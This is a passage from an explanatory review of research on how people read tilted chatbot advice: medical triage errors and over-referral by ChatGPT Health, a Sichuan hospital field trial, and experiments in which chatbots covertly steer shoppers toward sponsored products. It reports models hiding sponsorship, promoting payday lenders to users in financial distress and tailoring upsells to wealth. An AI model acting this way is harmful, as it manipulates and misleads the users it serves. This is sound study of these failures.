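With r at 0.6, the estimates for the four levels are 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, which round to 2, 2, 3 and 3. The advisor gets both middle levels right, but it tells people who could stay at home to see a doctor, and people with emergencies to see one within 48 hours. Any r below two-thirds gives the same result. For a case halfway between 3 and 4, the estimate is 3.1, so the advisor picks the less urgent option, as ChatGPT Health usually did. Yet the advisor treats errors in both directions as equally bad, so a user who called it cautious or bold would be wrong.

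Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern a "central-tendency bias" and suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the training data. Any scale with a top and bottom exaggerates this pattern, because errors on home cases can only be too high and errors on emergencies can only be too low. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another triage tool, tested on 10,030 cases with a five-level hospital scale. The tool rated 67% of the most urgent cases too low, almost always by one level, and 66% of the level 3 cases too high. Hardly any cases belonged to the two least urgent levels, so level 3 was effectively the bottom of the scale.

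If weak evidence is the cause, better evidence should reduce errors at both ends of the urgency scale. At the lower end, the share of home cases that ChatGPT Health rated too urgent fell from 95% to 34% when the prompt included test results and other findings. In the sore throat case, the chatbot sent the patient to a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when the prompt included no test for strep, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. It often gave the reason that someone should check for strep. When the prompt included a negative strep test, it never sent the patient to a doctor. Much of its apparent caution was therefore a reasonable response to missing information. The physicians' standard was arguably too strict here, because it required the same confident "stay at home" with and without the test.

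At the upper end, misses rose from 47% to 56% when the findings were added, a difference that could easily be chance. In the DKA scenario, the chatbot recommended the emergency room every time when it had only the symptoms, but missed the emergency in 5 of 16 answers when it also had the blood results. In its explanations, it called the condition "early" or "mild" and described normal potassium as reassuring. It seems to have misinterpreted the blood results, although a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its answer.

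The needless referrals to the emergency room also look more like failures to recognize the condition than the result of an attitude toward risk. Of the 35 answers that sent a less urgent case there, 22 concerned Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face that resembles a stroke. ChatGPT Health seems to advise emergency care when symptoms match a well-known emergency, but to miss danger that depends on how an illness will develop. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, told NPR much the same: when timing mattered, the chatbot both overestimated and underestimated how long a patient could wait.

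A stated probability of danger would help separate these explanations, as it does with a pessimist. The prompt did ask for a confidence score, but confidence in an answer is different from the probability of danger, and chatbots tend to report high confidence even when they are wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 96% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

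ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line when users mention suicidal thoughts, but even this most visible sign of caution did not reliably appear when users were in danger. In one scenario, the patient had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only the symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. Across seven such scenarios, each tested with and without findings, the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases. Its absence therefore gives a user little reason to conclude that the system assessed the risk as low.

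### OpenAI's reply and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson said that people do not normally use ChatGPT Health the way the study did. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving it before a wider release.

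The objection has some force. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health. The researchers used only the basic variant of each case and changed the format of the question and answer. On the four emergency cases, the models rated the urgency too low 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

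All the free answers that counted as too low were scored as "24 to 48 hours", but most told the patient to get help the same day, and many added a condition. For the patient with symptoms of DKA, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and to go to the emergency room if they were high or if the patient could not measure them. Reducing such an answer to one letter discards the condition, which is the most useful part. A user who reads "go if your glucose is above 250" learns the advisor's threshold more quickly than any record of recommendations without conditions could show it. About 60% of the free answers contained a condition of this kind, and 37% asked the patient a question.

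Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had some of the answers reviewed by a physician, who did not agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours and used an inhaler four times with partial relief, but could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy had told NBC News that any doctor would send this patient to hospital. One physician's disagreement does not settle whether the case was an emergency, but 28 of the 33 misses count as misses only if it was. Part of ChatGPT Health's boldness may reflect a disagreement about the threshold for emergency care that also exists among doctors.

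ChatGPT Health has changed a good deal since January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with those from older models and other physicians, and judged that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs or failed to refer people for care. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the service's release to US users in July, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. Neither announcement gives the rates of needless and missed referrals at each level of urgency, so they do not show whether the two boundaries have moved.

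*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested 150 answers to questions about breathing problems and found errors in both directions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4.7% of cases too low and 5.3% too high, which suggests no strong lean either way. It rated 4 of the 50 high-risk cases too low. These cases differ from those of Ramaswamy and colleagues, so the low error rates do not prove that the newer model would handle the asthma case correctly. But a user who learned in January that ChatGPT exaggerates minor complaints should not assume that it still does.

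### Does "see a professional" protect the patient or the company?

The triage results are some evidence against the common explanation that ChatGPT Health is cautious because its maker is deliberately limiting its liability. A single recommendation cannot distinguish fear of lawsuits from concern for the patient. But a company that feared lawsuits would presumably fear a missed emergency most, and would want the system to be most cautious when deciding whether to send someone to the emergency room. ChatGPT Health was more cautious where a miss would usually do little harm than where a miss could kill someone.

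A cruder form of liability avoidance would fit the results better. If training had rewarded a model for telling people to see a doctor, whatever their complaint, the model might have learned to give that advice by default. Both middle levels of this scale amount to that advice. The model would then tell both the patient with the sore throat and the patient with the asthma attack to see a doctor, even though the second needs a hospital. No evidence shows that this happened to ChatGPT Health, but the possibility means that a self-protective motive need not make a system safer, or even more cautious.

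In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models from eight developers for recommendations on 19 mental health cases and collected 35,055 answers. They wrote each case in three ways: as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of their answers to clinicians. They said they were not a doctor or not qualified to advise in 14% and 6% of these answers, respectively.

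The models also volunteered less to patients. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked generally what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. Their ratings of the drug do not explain the difference. Twenty models never volunteered it to patients, yet when Flathers and colleagues had those models rate treatments from −3 to +3, they gave it an average of 2.2 for patients and 2.0 for clinicians. When patients asked directly about medication, however, the models recommended it in 79% of answers, so the omission was mostly limited to general advice.

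A company worried about liability would want its model to behave this way, since a clinician who acts on the advice takes on much of the responsibility, but several explanations that don't involve liability are at least as good. Advice to consult a professional is often redundant for a clinician, while a patient needs one to get a prescription drug. The prompts also differed in how often they named the diagnosis. Of the 17 cases that had one, the clinician's version named it in all 17, the caregiver's in only six and the patient's in seven. Someone who describes symptoms without a diagnosis has a better reason to see a professional, whoever gives the advice. Flathers and colleagues plan to release all of the answers, and comparing only the cases in which every version names the diagnosis would remove this difference.

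The gap between patients and clinicians appeared in all 41 models, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. An AI model judged whether each answer recommended a professional. Among the answers that human coders checked, the model found this advice in 85%, while the coders found it in 74%. The coders also often disagreed with each other.

Differences between models from the same company are harder to explain by fear of lawsuits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was not a doctor in about 60% of its answers to patients and caregivers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 1% or fewer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in over 90%, and its Qwen 3.8 Max in 4% or fewer. Each company's exposure to lawsuits is unlikely to have changed that much between models. Two small Google models also differed in triage. On the multiple-choice version of the 60 cases, the larger tended to overstate urgency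 and the smaller to understate it, according to *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026). Such differences seem more likely to come from details of training than from company policy.

Advice to talk to a professional appears in 95% of these models' answers, so a patient who receives it has little reason to change their estimate of how ill they are. The recommended timing, or a condition for going sooner, is more informative.

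### How users interpret refusals and disclaimers

How people interpret such caution is a separate question, which the available experiments only partly answer. In the most detailed experiment, on refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Let Them Down Easy!*) had 480 people read a chatbot's answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes from someone compiling a book or from someone looking for material to offend people. The chatbot refused outright, refused with an explanation, suggested a safer topic, gave a vague answer without saying it was holding anything back, or answered in full. Participants rated each answer for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating it was.

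People liked full answers best, even when the researchers had assigned them a harmful motive for asking. Among the ways of withholding an answer, they preferred a vague response, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with an outright refusal. But an outright refusal shows users where the advisor draws a line, while a vague answer conceals that there is one. A developer that trained its model to please users would therefore tend to remove the evidence they need to work out the advisor's threshold.

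People also seem to care about the reason for a refusal. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can come across as moralizing or as a judgment of the user. The votes cannot confirm this, because they show only which answer people preferred, and models usually give the two kinds of refusal to different kinds of prompt.

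Neither study measured whether people think a chatbot refuses, or adds a disclaimer, to protect its maker. Zheng and colleagues asked questions after each answer but did not ask why the chatbot had responded as it did, and Pasch asked no questions. Both studies also dealt mainly with refusals, whereas a medical chatbot more often answers and then adds a referral. Lu and colleagues asked about a source's bias and intent to persuade, but a company that doesn't want to persuade anyone can still want to avoid a lawsuit.

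The belief could matter a great deal for what users do. Someone who takes "see a doctor" for legal boilerplate has a reason to ignore it, which usually does no harm if the complaint is minor. But in the sore throat case, the chatbot gave that advice because nobody had tested for strep, so a user who took it for boilerplate would have dismissed a sound medical reason to see a doctor.

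## Do patients and doctors correct for a chatbot's tilt? A field experiment

In the Crawford–Sobel game, users allow for an advisor's known bias and still learn from its advice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested how a chatbot's tilted advice affects real medical decisions, where a doctor also has a say.

The experiment took place at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, between 2 June and 3 July 2025. Patients there book specialists without seeing a family doctor first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Nearly half the patients are farmers, and few are likely to have had much experience with AI. Chen and colleagues randomly chose 117 of the 179 doctors to receive some patients with access to a chatbot. A random half of the people who booked online with these doctors got a link to the chatbot. This produced 5,828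 visits with access and 5,838 without. The other 62 doctors had 6,010 visits, all without access. Nobody told the doctors about the experiment.

A startup had built the chatbot on a widely used language model. A notice on the chatbot's screen said that it did not replace a doctor. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17%. Users were more likely than other patients to be young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

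### Which way the chatbot leaned

The chatbot usually brought up tests and medicines itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 58% of its replies. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 19% for ordinary medicines, 8% for antibiotics and 4% for traditional Chinese medicine (TCM).

These figures probably overstate the tilt. GPT-4o, another AI model, classified the replies and counted "do not take antibiotics on your own" as a caution, although that is no reason to refuse a doctor's prescription. Patients can take medicine at home on their own but cannot order their own CT scan, so even a neutral advisor would attach more warnings to medicines. Unlike the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health's triage, Chen and colleagues also had no standard for the right advice in each case, so their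 data show the direction of the chatbot's advice but not how far it was from the best advice.

When Chen and colleagues gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, all six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's caution about medicines depends on its developers' choices as well as medical evidence. This conclusion is reasonable, since models that differ so much cannot all be neutral, but the comparison does not show which model is closest to neutral.

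They attribute the tilt to fear of liability, because a developer risks more when its chatbot recommends a drug that causes harm than when it recommends an unnecessary test. They cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. But this chatbot came from a startup, and the evidence about the startup's motive is indirect. The tilt would also benefit the hospital, which depends heavily on service fees and cannot mark up medicines. But the six other models lean the same way and have no connection to the hospital, so its revenue is probably not the cause.

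### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The table shows how access changed the outcome of visits, in percentage points. The estimates in the last column assume that the link affected only the 17% who used the chatbot.

| Outcome | Share of all visits | Effect of offering access (95% interval) | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −27 |
| TCM | 18% | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.8) | −13 |
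| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) | +16 |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to 0.2) | −7 |

Decisions therefore moved in the direction of the advice, though total spending did not clearly change. The preregistration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), listed prescriptions and tests among the main outcomes, but the researchers had not predicted a direction or mentioned a tilt. They had also planned for two weeks instead of a month. The effect on prescriptions is far too large to be due to chance, but the link to the tilt is a later interpretation.

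The estimated effects on users are harder to accept. The chatbot mentioned TCM in only 11% of its replies, and so in at most 14% of its conversations. Specific warnings could have reduced TCM prescriptions by 13 points only if nearly all of those patients would otherwise have received TCM but didn't. The true reduction could be as small as 5 points, and patients may have applied general warnings about medicine to TCM. But the hospital also messaged everyone in the access group, encouraging them to use the chatbot before the visit. If that message led some people to look up their symptoms elsewhere, the chatbot effect estimated in the last column would wrongly include the effect of those searches.

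Chen and colleagues found no spillover to patients without access to the chatbot, who received about the same care whether or not their doctor also saw patients with access. The doctors' habits also showed no change after the experiment. However, the 117 doctors each saw only eight or nine chatbot users on average during the month, so they had little chance to learn from these patients' requests.

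The effect on patients may have lasted longer. From October to December, those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a visit, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared.

### Following tilted advice without being fooled by it

If patients had recognized the tilt and fully corrected for it, the advice should have changed their decisions only as much as its new information warranted. For example, suppose a test would help 25% of patients, and the chatbot recommends one to all of those patients and to 40% of the rest. It would then recommend a test to 55% of patients, about the share of replies in the hospital's logs that recommended one without caution.

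A patient who knows these rates and receives a recommendation should raise their estimate of the chance that a test would help from 25% to 25/55, or about 45%. A patient who thinks the chatbot recommends only useful tests would raise it to 100%. If the chatbot doesn't recommend a test, both should conclude that the test would not help. Full correction therefore keeps patients' average *belief* at 25% across everyone who asks, while taking the advice literally raises it to 55%.

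Patients' average *decision* can change even if they fully correct for the tilt. Suppose they want a test whenever the chance that it would help is above 30%. Before the advice, nobody wants one. Afterwards, the 55% who received a recommendation do, whether they corrected for the tilt or took the advice literally. Correcting would change their decisions only if they needed a chance above 45% before they wanted a test. An increase in testing is therefore compatible with full correction, and the experiment did not measure what patients believed.

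Patients may also have recognized the tilt and agreed with it. A patient who would rather have several needless tests than miss one illness has no reason to correct advice that reflects the same priorities. Such a patient may already have wanted a test, and the chatbot may only have told them which one to ask for in a nine-minute consultation.

The drop in prescriptions is just as ambiguous. Overprescription is well documented in China, and some of the chatbot's cautions were ordinary medical information. For example, it told one patient that antibiotics would not relieve the pressure inside a damaged tooth. A patient could stop wanting antibiotics after learning this without being misled about the chatbot's motives.

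### What patients and doctors reported

Only 13% of patients answered a survey after the visit. Among those who did, 84% of the chatbot's users called it very helpful, and 84.5% of patients with access to it said they would fully comply with the doctor's advice, compared with about 90% of those without access. Hospital records showed no clear difference between the two groups in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors had ordered. The survey answers suggest that patients took the chatbot seriously, but people can find advice helpful whether they correct for its tilt, have the same tilt themselves or don't notice it. Chen and colleagues report no question about whether the chatbot leaned towards tests or whose interests it served.

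The doctors could also have corrected for the tilt, since they decided what to prescribe and which tests to order, and 81% of the surveyed users said they had told their doctor about the chatbot. Doctors in the exposed group estimated that 25% of their patients had used AI before the visit, compared with 16% in the other group. This 9-point difference is close to the true share of visits in which their patients had used this chatbot. Doctors seem to have noticed that patients were consulting AI, but they may not have known which way it leaned.

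The effects were much larger among doctors who said that patients' outside knowledge was very helpful. For their patients, access reduced prescriptions by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. For the other doctors' patients, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed. This suggests that much of the effect depended on doctors accepting what patients asked for or told them. But a doctor who gives little weight to patients' opinions will block a chatbot's tilt without noticing it, so whether doctors follow the advice is poor evidence of whether they recognize the tilt.

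Doctors may also have ordered more tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed better informed and more willing to complain. In that case, the increase would not reflect the chatbot's recommendations. Chen and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they consider it less likely because the increase was concentrated among the doctors most open to patients' input. That is some evidence against this explanation, but the researchers asked doctors about their openness only after the experiment, when seeing such patients could have influenced their answers.

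### What would show whether patients recognize the tilt

The hospital had one chatbot with one tilt, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) varied the tilt in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much to invest in a fund or send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. In a version instructed to make users feel confident, 77% did. Participants did not know which version they had.

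The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it favoured what each person already thought. The more slanted version had no clear effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and correct for it, but are influenced by any slant beyond that. If so, patients in Sichuan with little experience of chatbots would have corrected too little.

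However, even users who took every word literally could have moved closer together if the useful information in the ordinary version outweighed its slant, so the results don't prove that users corrected for it. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did, which fits the idea that they had learned to allow for slant. But they also found the conversations more useful, so they may just have paid more attention.

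Research on stock analysts, whose recommendations lean towards "buy", comes closer to separating the explanations. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that large investors did not react unusually to "buy" and sold on "hold", as if they read each recommendation as less favourable than its wording. Small investors bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold". Large investors also discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst's firm had ties to the company. Small investors made no such distinction, and their trades earned poor returns. If they had followed the recommendations because they contained useful information, their returns should not have been poor, so a failure to allow for the tilt explains the pattern better.

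A hospital could run a similar experiment by telling a random half of the chatbot's users how often it recommends tests to people who turn out not to need them. In the example above, this would lower a literal-minded patient's estimate from 100% to 45%, but would not affect a patient who already knew the rates. If testing then fell among the informed patients, some of them had probably missed the tilt before being told. They might have missed it even if testing did not fall, because a patient who wants a test at any chance above 30% would want one at both 45% and 100%.

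Researchers would therefore also need to measure beliefs directly. Before the visit, they could ask patients how many of 100 people with the same complaint the chatbot would send for a test, and how many of those tests would help, and pay them a small amount for accurate answers. Researchers could check the first answer against the conversation logs and the second against an estimate from medical follow-up. Asking patients how many needless tests they would accept to find one illness would also show which of them share the chatbot's priorities.

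Whether the advice was informative depends on what the extra tests found. Researchers can't tell which individual tests were extra, but they could compare the share of all visits in which a test revealed a treatable illness, with and without access to the chatbot. If testing rose by 2.7 points and this share did not rise, the extra tests found little of use. Chen and colleagues do not report test results. Even with those results, a small gain would be hard to detect, because only one in six visits in the access group involved the chatbot.

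## Can shoppers tell when a chatbot is selling? The sponsored-books experiments

Chen and colleagues did not ask patients in Sichuan whether they had noticed the chatbot's bias towards tests. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked shoppers a similar question in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They could check the answers because they had created their chatbot's bias and knew which products it favoured.

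Two preregistered experiments in January and February 2026 included 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Three-quarters of them used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Each person picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it afterwards. A fifth of the books people saw were sponsored. A computer chose these at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the rest.

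In the search condition, participants used an ordinary search engine that put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten books. The other four conditions used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The neutral chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all five in the same plain way. The persuasive chatbot had instructions to talk users into choosing the sponsored book. The labelled chatbot was just as persuasive, but participants read a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label beside it. The concealed chatbot had instructions to persuade users without letting them notice. Each chatbot ran on one of five models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2), and the results did not differ reliably between them.

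| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive, labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive, concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Concealing the persuasion made it less effective, though it still led clearly more people to choose sponsored books than the neutral chatbot did.

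### What shoppers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. Most failures came from people who noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With the concealed chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. The figures imply that about one person in ten also suspected bias in the search and neutral conditions, where their guesses were not much better than chance. So some of the people who suspected the concealed chatbot would probably have suspected any shop.

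Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because they valued the books it steered them to as much as others valued books they had chosen freely. But indifference would also explain this result. Most participants gave up a book that typically cost about $7 for a dollar, so they cared little which book they got and were probably easy to steer. The sponsored books also suited them about as well as the others would have. Shoppers might resist more if the sponsor's product were worse or more expensive.

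The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Among users of the persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell 5.2 points from about 38%, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept theirs changed their minds.

### How much the "Sponsored" label helped

The label and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points (95% interval: a fall of 15 to a rise of 4), so they may have had some effect, but the difference could also be due to chance. The instruction to persuade had raised the share 34 points above the neutral chatbot's. The label and warning removed about a sixth of that increase, and even a 15-point fall would have removed less than half. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because the unlabelled version ran in January and the labelled one in February, with different recruits.

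People who chose a labelled book had not necessarily been fooled. Sponsorship was random, so the label was a reason to discount the chatbot's praise but not to avoid the book. However, participants chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time, compared with 27% for users of the neutral chatbot. If they had discounted the praise completely, the two rates should have been about the same.

The detection accuracy of 35.1% in this condition is hard to interpret because the question was about bias, and someone who had seen the labels might not regard openly declared promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments, though the experiment did not test this directly. But when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, people in the labelled condition gave up their books about as often as those who had seen no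 labels, which suggests that they had not learned everything that mattered from the labels.

### Why one conversation reveals so little

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product recommended, with the sponsor's intervention) − P(product recommended, without it).

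A shopper sees one recommendation and does not know what the chatbot would have recommended without a sponsor. Suppose a chatbot shows five books, one of which, chosen at random, is secretly sponsored. A sincere chatbot recommends the book that suits the shopper best, which is the sponsored one 20% of the time. A steering chatbot recommends the sponsored one 90% of the time. If the shopper has no idea which book is sponsored, either chatbot has a one in five chance of recommending the third book. A shopper who thought there was a 50% chance of steering before seeing that recommendation should still think so afterwards.

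If the recommended book carries a label, however, the probability of steering rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the advisor also recommends a labeled book from a second set of five, the probability rises to 95%. Shoppers who compare the labels with the recommendations can therefore learn a good deal about the advisor, even though the labels provide no information about the quality of the books.

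The wording of the advice also gives some clues. The persuasive chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others, and wrote 67 more words about them. But a sincere advisor would also write more warmly about its favourite. The chatbot also linked sponsored books to the user's own tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books. All five books had come up in a search based on the user's request, so it could usually find a plausible reason for any of them. Outright false claims were rare, so checking facts would seldom have exposed the chatbot. The advice in Immorlica and colleagues' example was also hard to catch this way, because it misled only through its choice of which true facts to mention.

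The chatbot's warnings about other books may have mattered more than its praise. Users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats only to the unsponsored books than when it treated all books alike. This is a correlation, because the model selected when to use each tactic, and some users may have prompted more warnings than others. But it suggests another way to misread caution. A shopper told that a thriller "may feel slow" could easily take the caveat as a sign of honesty, even though the chatbot has attached caveats to every book except the one it is selling.

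A chatbot can also favour a product consistently without any sponsor. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend skincare products with identical specifications, and the models chose the well-known brands every time. This preference disappeared when a competitor's rating was higher by even less than a tenth of a star. A shopper who noticed the preference for well-known brands and suspected a paid arrangement would have been wrong about the cause.

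### What repeated requests could expose

Asking a chatbot the same question many times lets a shopper compare its answers, which a single conversation does not. A chatbot with a sponsor will probably keep recommending the sponsor's product, as a biased advisor in the pot game kept naming one colour. How suspicious this repetition looks depends on how much the chatbot's recommendations vary when it has nothing to sell.

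Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how much recommendations vary in practice. In September 2026, they sent each of 117 real shopping questions three times to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. To compare two answers, they divided the number of products in both by the total number of different products across the two. Two lists of five products with two in common would score 2/8, or 0.25. Repeated answers to the same question scored an average of 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the analysis counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as an answer from ChatGPT and one from AI Overviews.

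ChatGPT was also the most likely to present a recommendation as its own. It used phrases such as "my pick" in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The next person to ask may get a different pick, even though such phrases suggest a settled preference. A single recommendation is therefore weak evidence even of what the chatbot usually recommends.

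This variation would make a sponsored product easier to spot. A product with a 30% chance of appearing in each answer would appear in all of five independent answers only about 0.24% of the time, compared with 59% for a product that the chatbot pushes in 90% of its answers. But a famous brand or an excellent product might also appear every time, so the shopper would still need to know how often the chatbot would recommend it without a sponsor.

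Repeating a request would not have helped participants in the books experiments spot the sponsored books, because the system never showed the same book twice in a session and chose new books to sponsor at random for each search. A real, months-long ad campaign would produce a clearer pattern across thousands of conversations, but an individual shopper sees very few of them.

Auditors could collect those conversations, but they would have to use the same website or app as shoppers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent each question through the interfaces that OpenAI and Google provide for software developers. On average, the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT had only 12% of their cited websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini had 15%. The audit did not test whether companies that advertise with a chatbot appear more often in its answers, so it provides no evidence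 of sponsored steering.

### What models do when a company asks them to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the chatbot's behaviour rather than the shopper's. They had 23 models act as a travel-booking assistant whose company earns a commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but did not require it. When the user asked for a flight, the assistant had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at roughly half the price.

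Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Users whose occupation suggested wealth got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, and poorer users 49%. Two shoppers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that ran the charity experiment, repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The user's wealth affected the model's recommendations much more than the company's profit did. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 7 points. This older model seems to have followed the instruction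 to favour sponsors regardless of how much the company would earn. A user who took a hard sell as a sign of a large commission would usually be wrong.

In another test by Wu and colleagues, users asked to book a particular unsponsored airline. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and in about 65% of those cases they didn't disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. The 65% figure is uncertain because another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. When Maier and colleagues had two models judge the same 1,000 answers from their own replication, GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% and an open model found it in 5%.

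### A short instruction from the user

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding one of four short instructions to their message. They tested ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Instruction from the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
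| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table may not be the main reason the most effective instruction worked, despite the paper's title. That instruction asked for a table and also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The price rule worked nearly as well alone, and no version asked only for a table. The two flights also differed mainly in price, so the user could easily state what a good choice was. A reader looking for a novel they will enjoy or a patient deciding whether to have a test has no such rule.

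The instruction works even if the user suspects nothing, which matters because more than three-quarters of the people who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported no bias. It is less useful for finding out whether a chatbot has a sponsor, because a chatbot without one that had recommended a more comfortable flight would also change its answer when told to pick the cheapest.

Similar instructions from the company were less reliable. When Maier and colleagues had the travel site tell GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interest, the rate fell from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues found that such instructions made most models favour the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put the user first. "The customer's interest" can be interpreted in more ways than "the cheapest acceptable flight".

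Maier and colleagues did not test their four instructions in the most worrying case, where a company told an assistant to promote payday lenders and a user described being in financial distress. Without them, the two OpenAI models named a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs.

### How chatbot advertising works now

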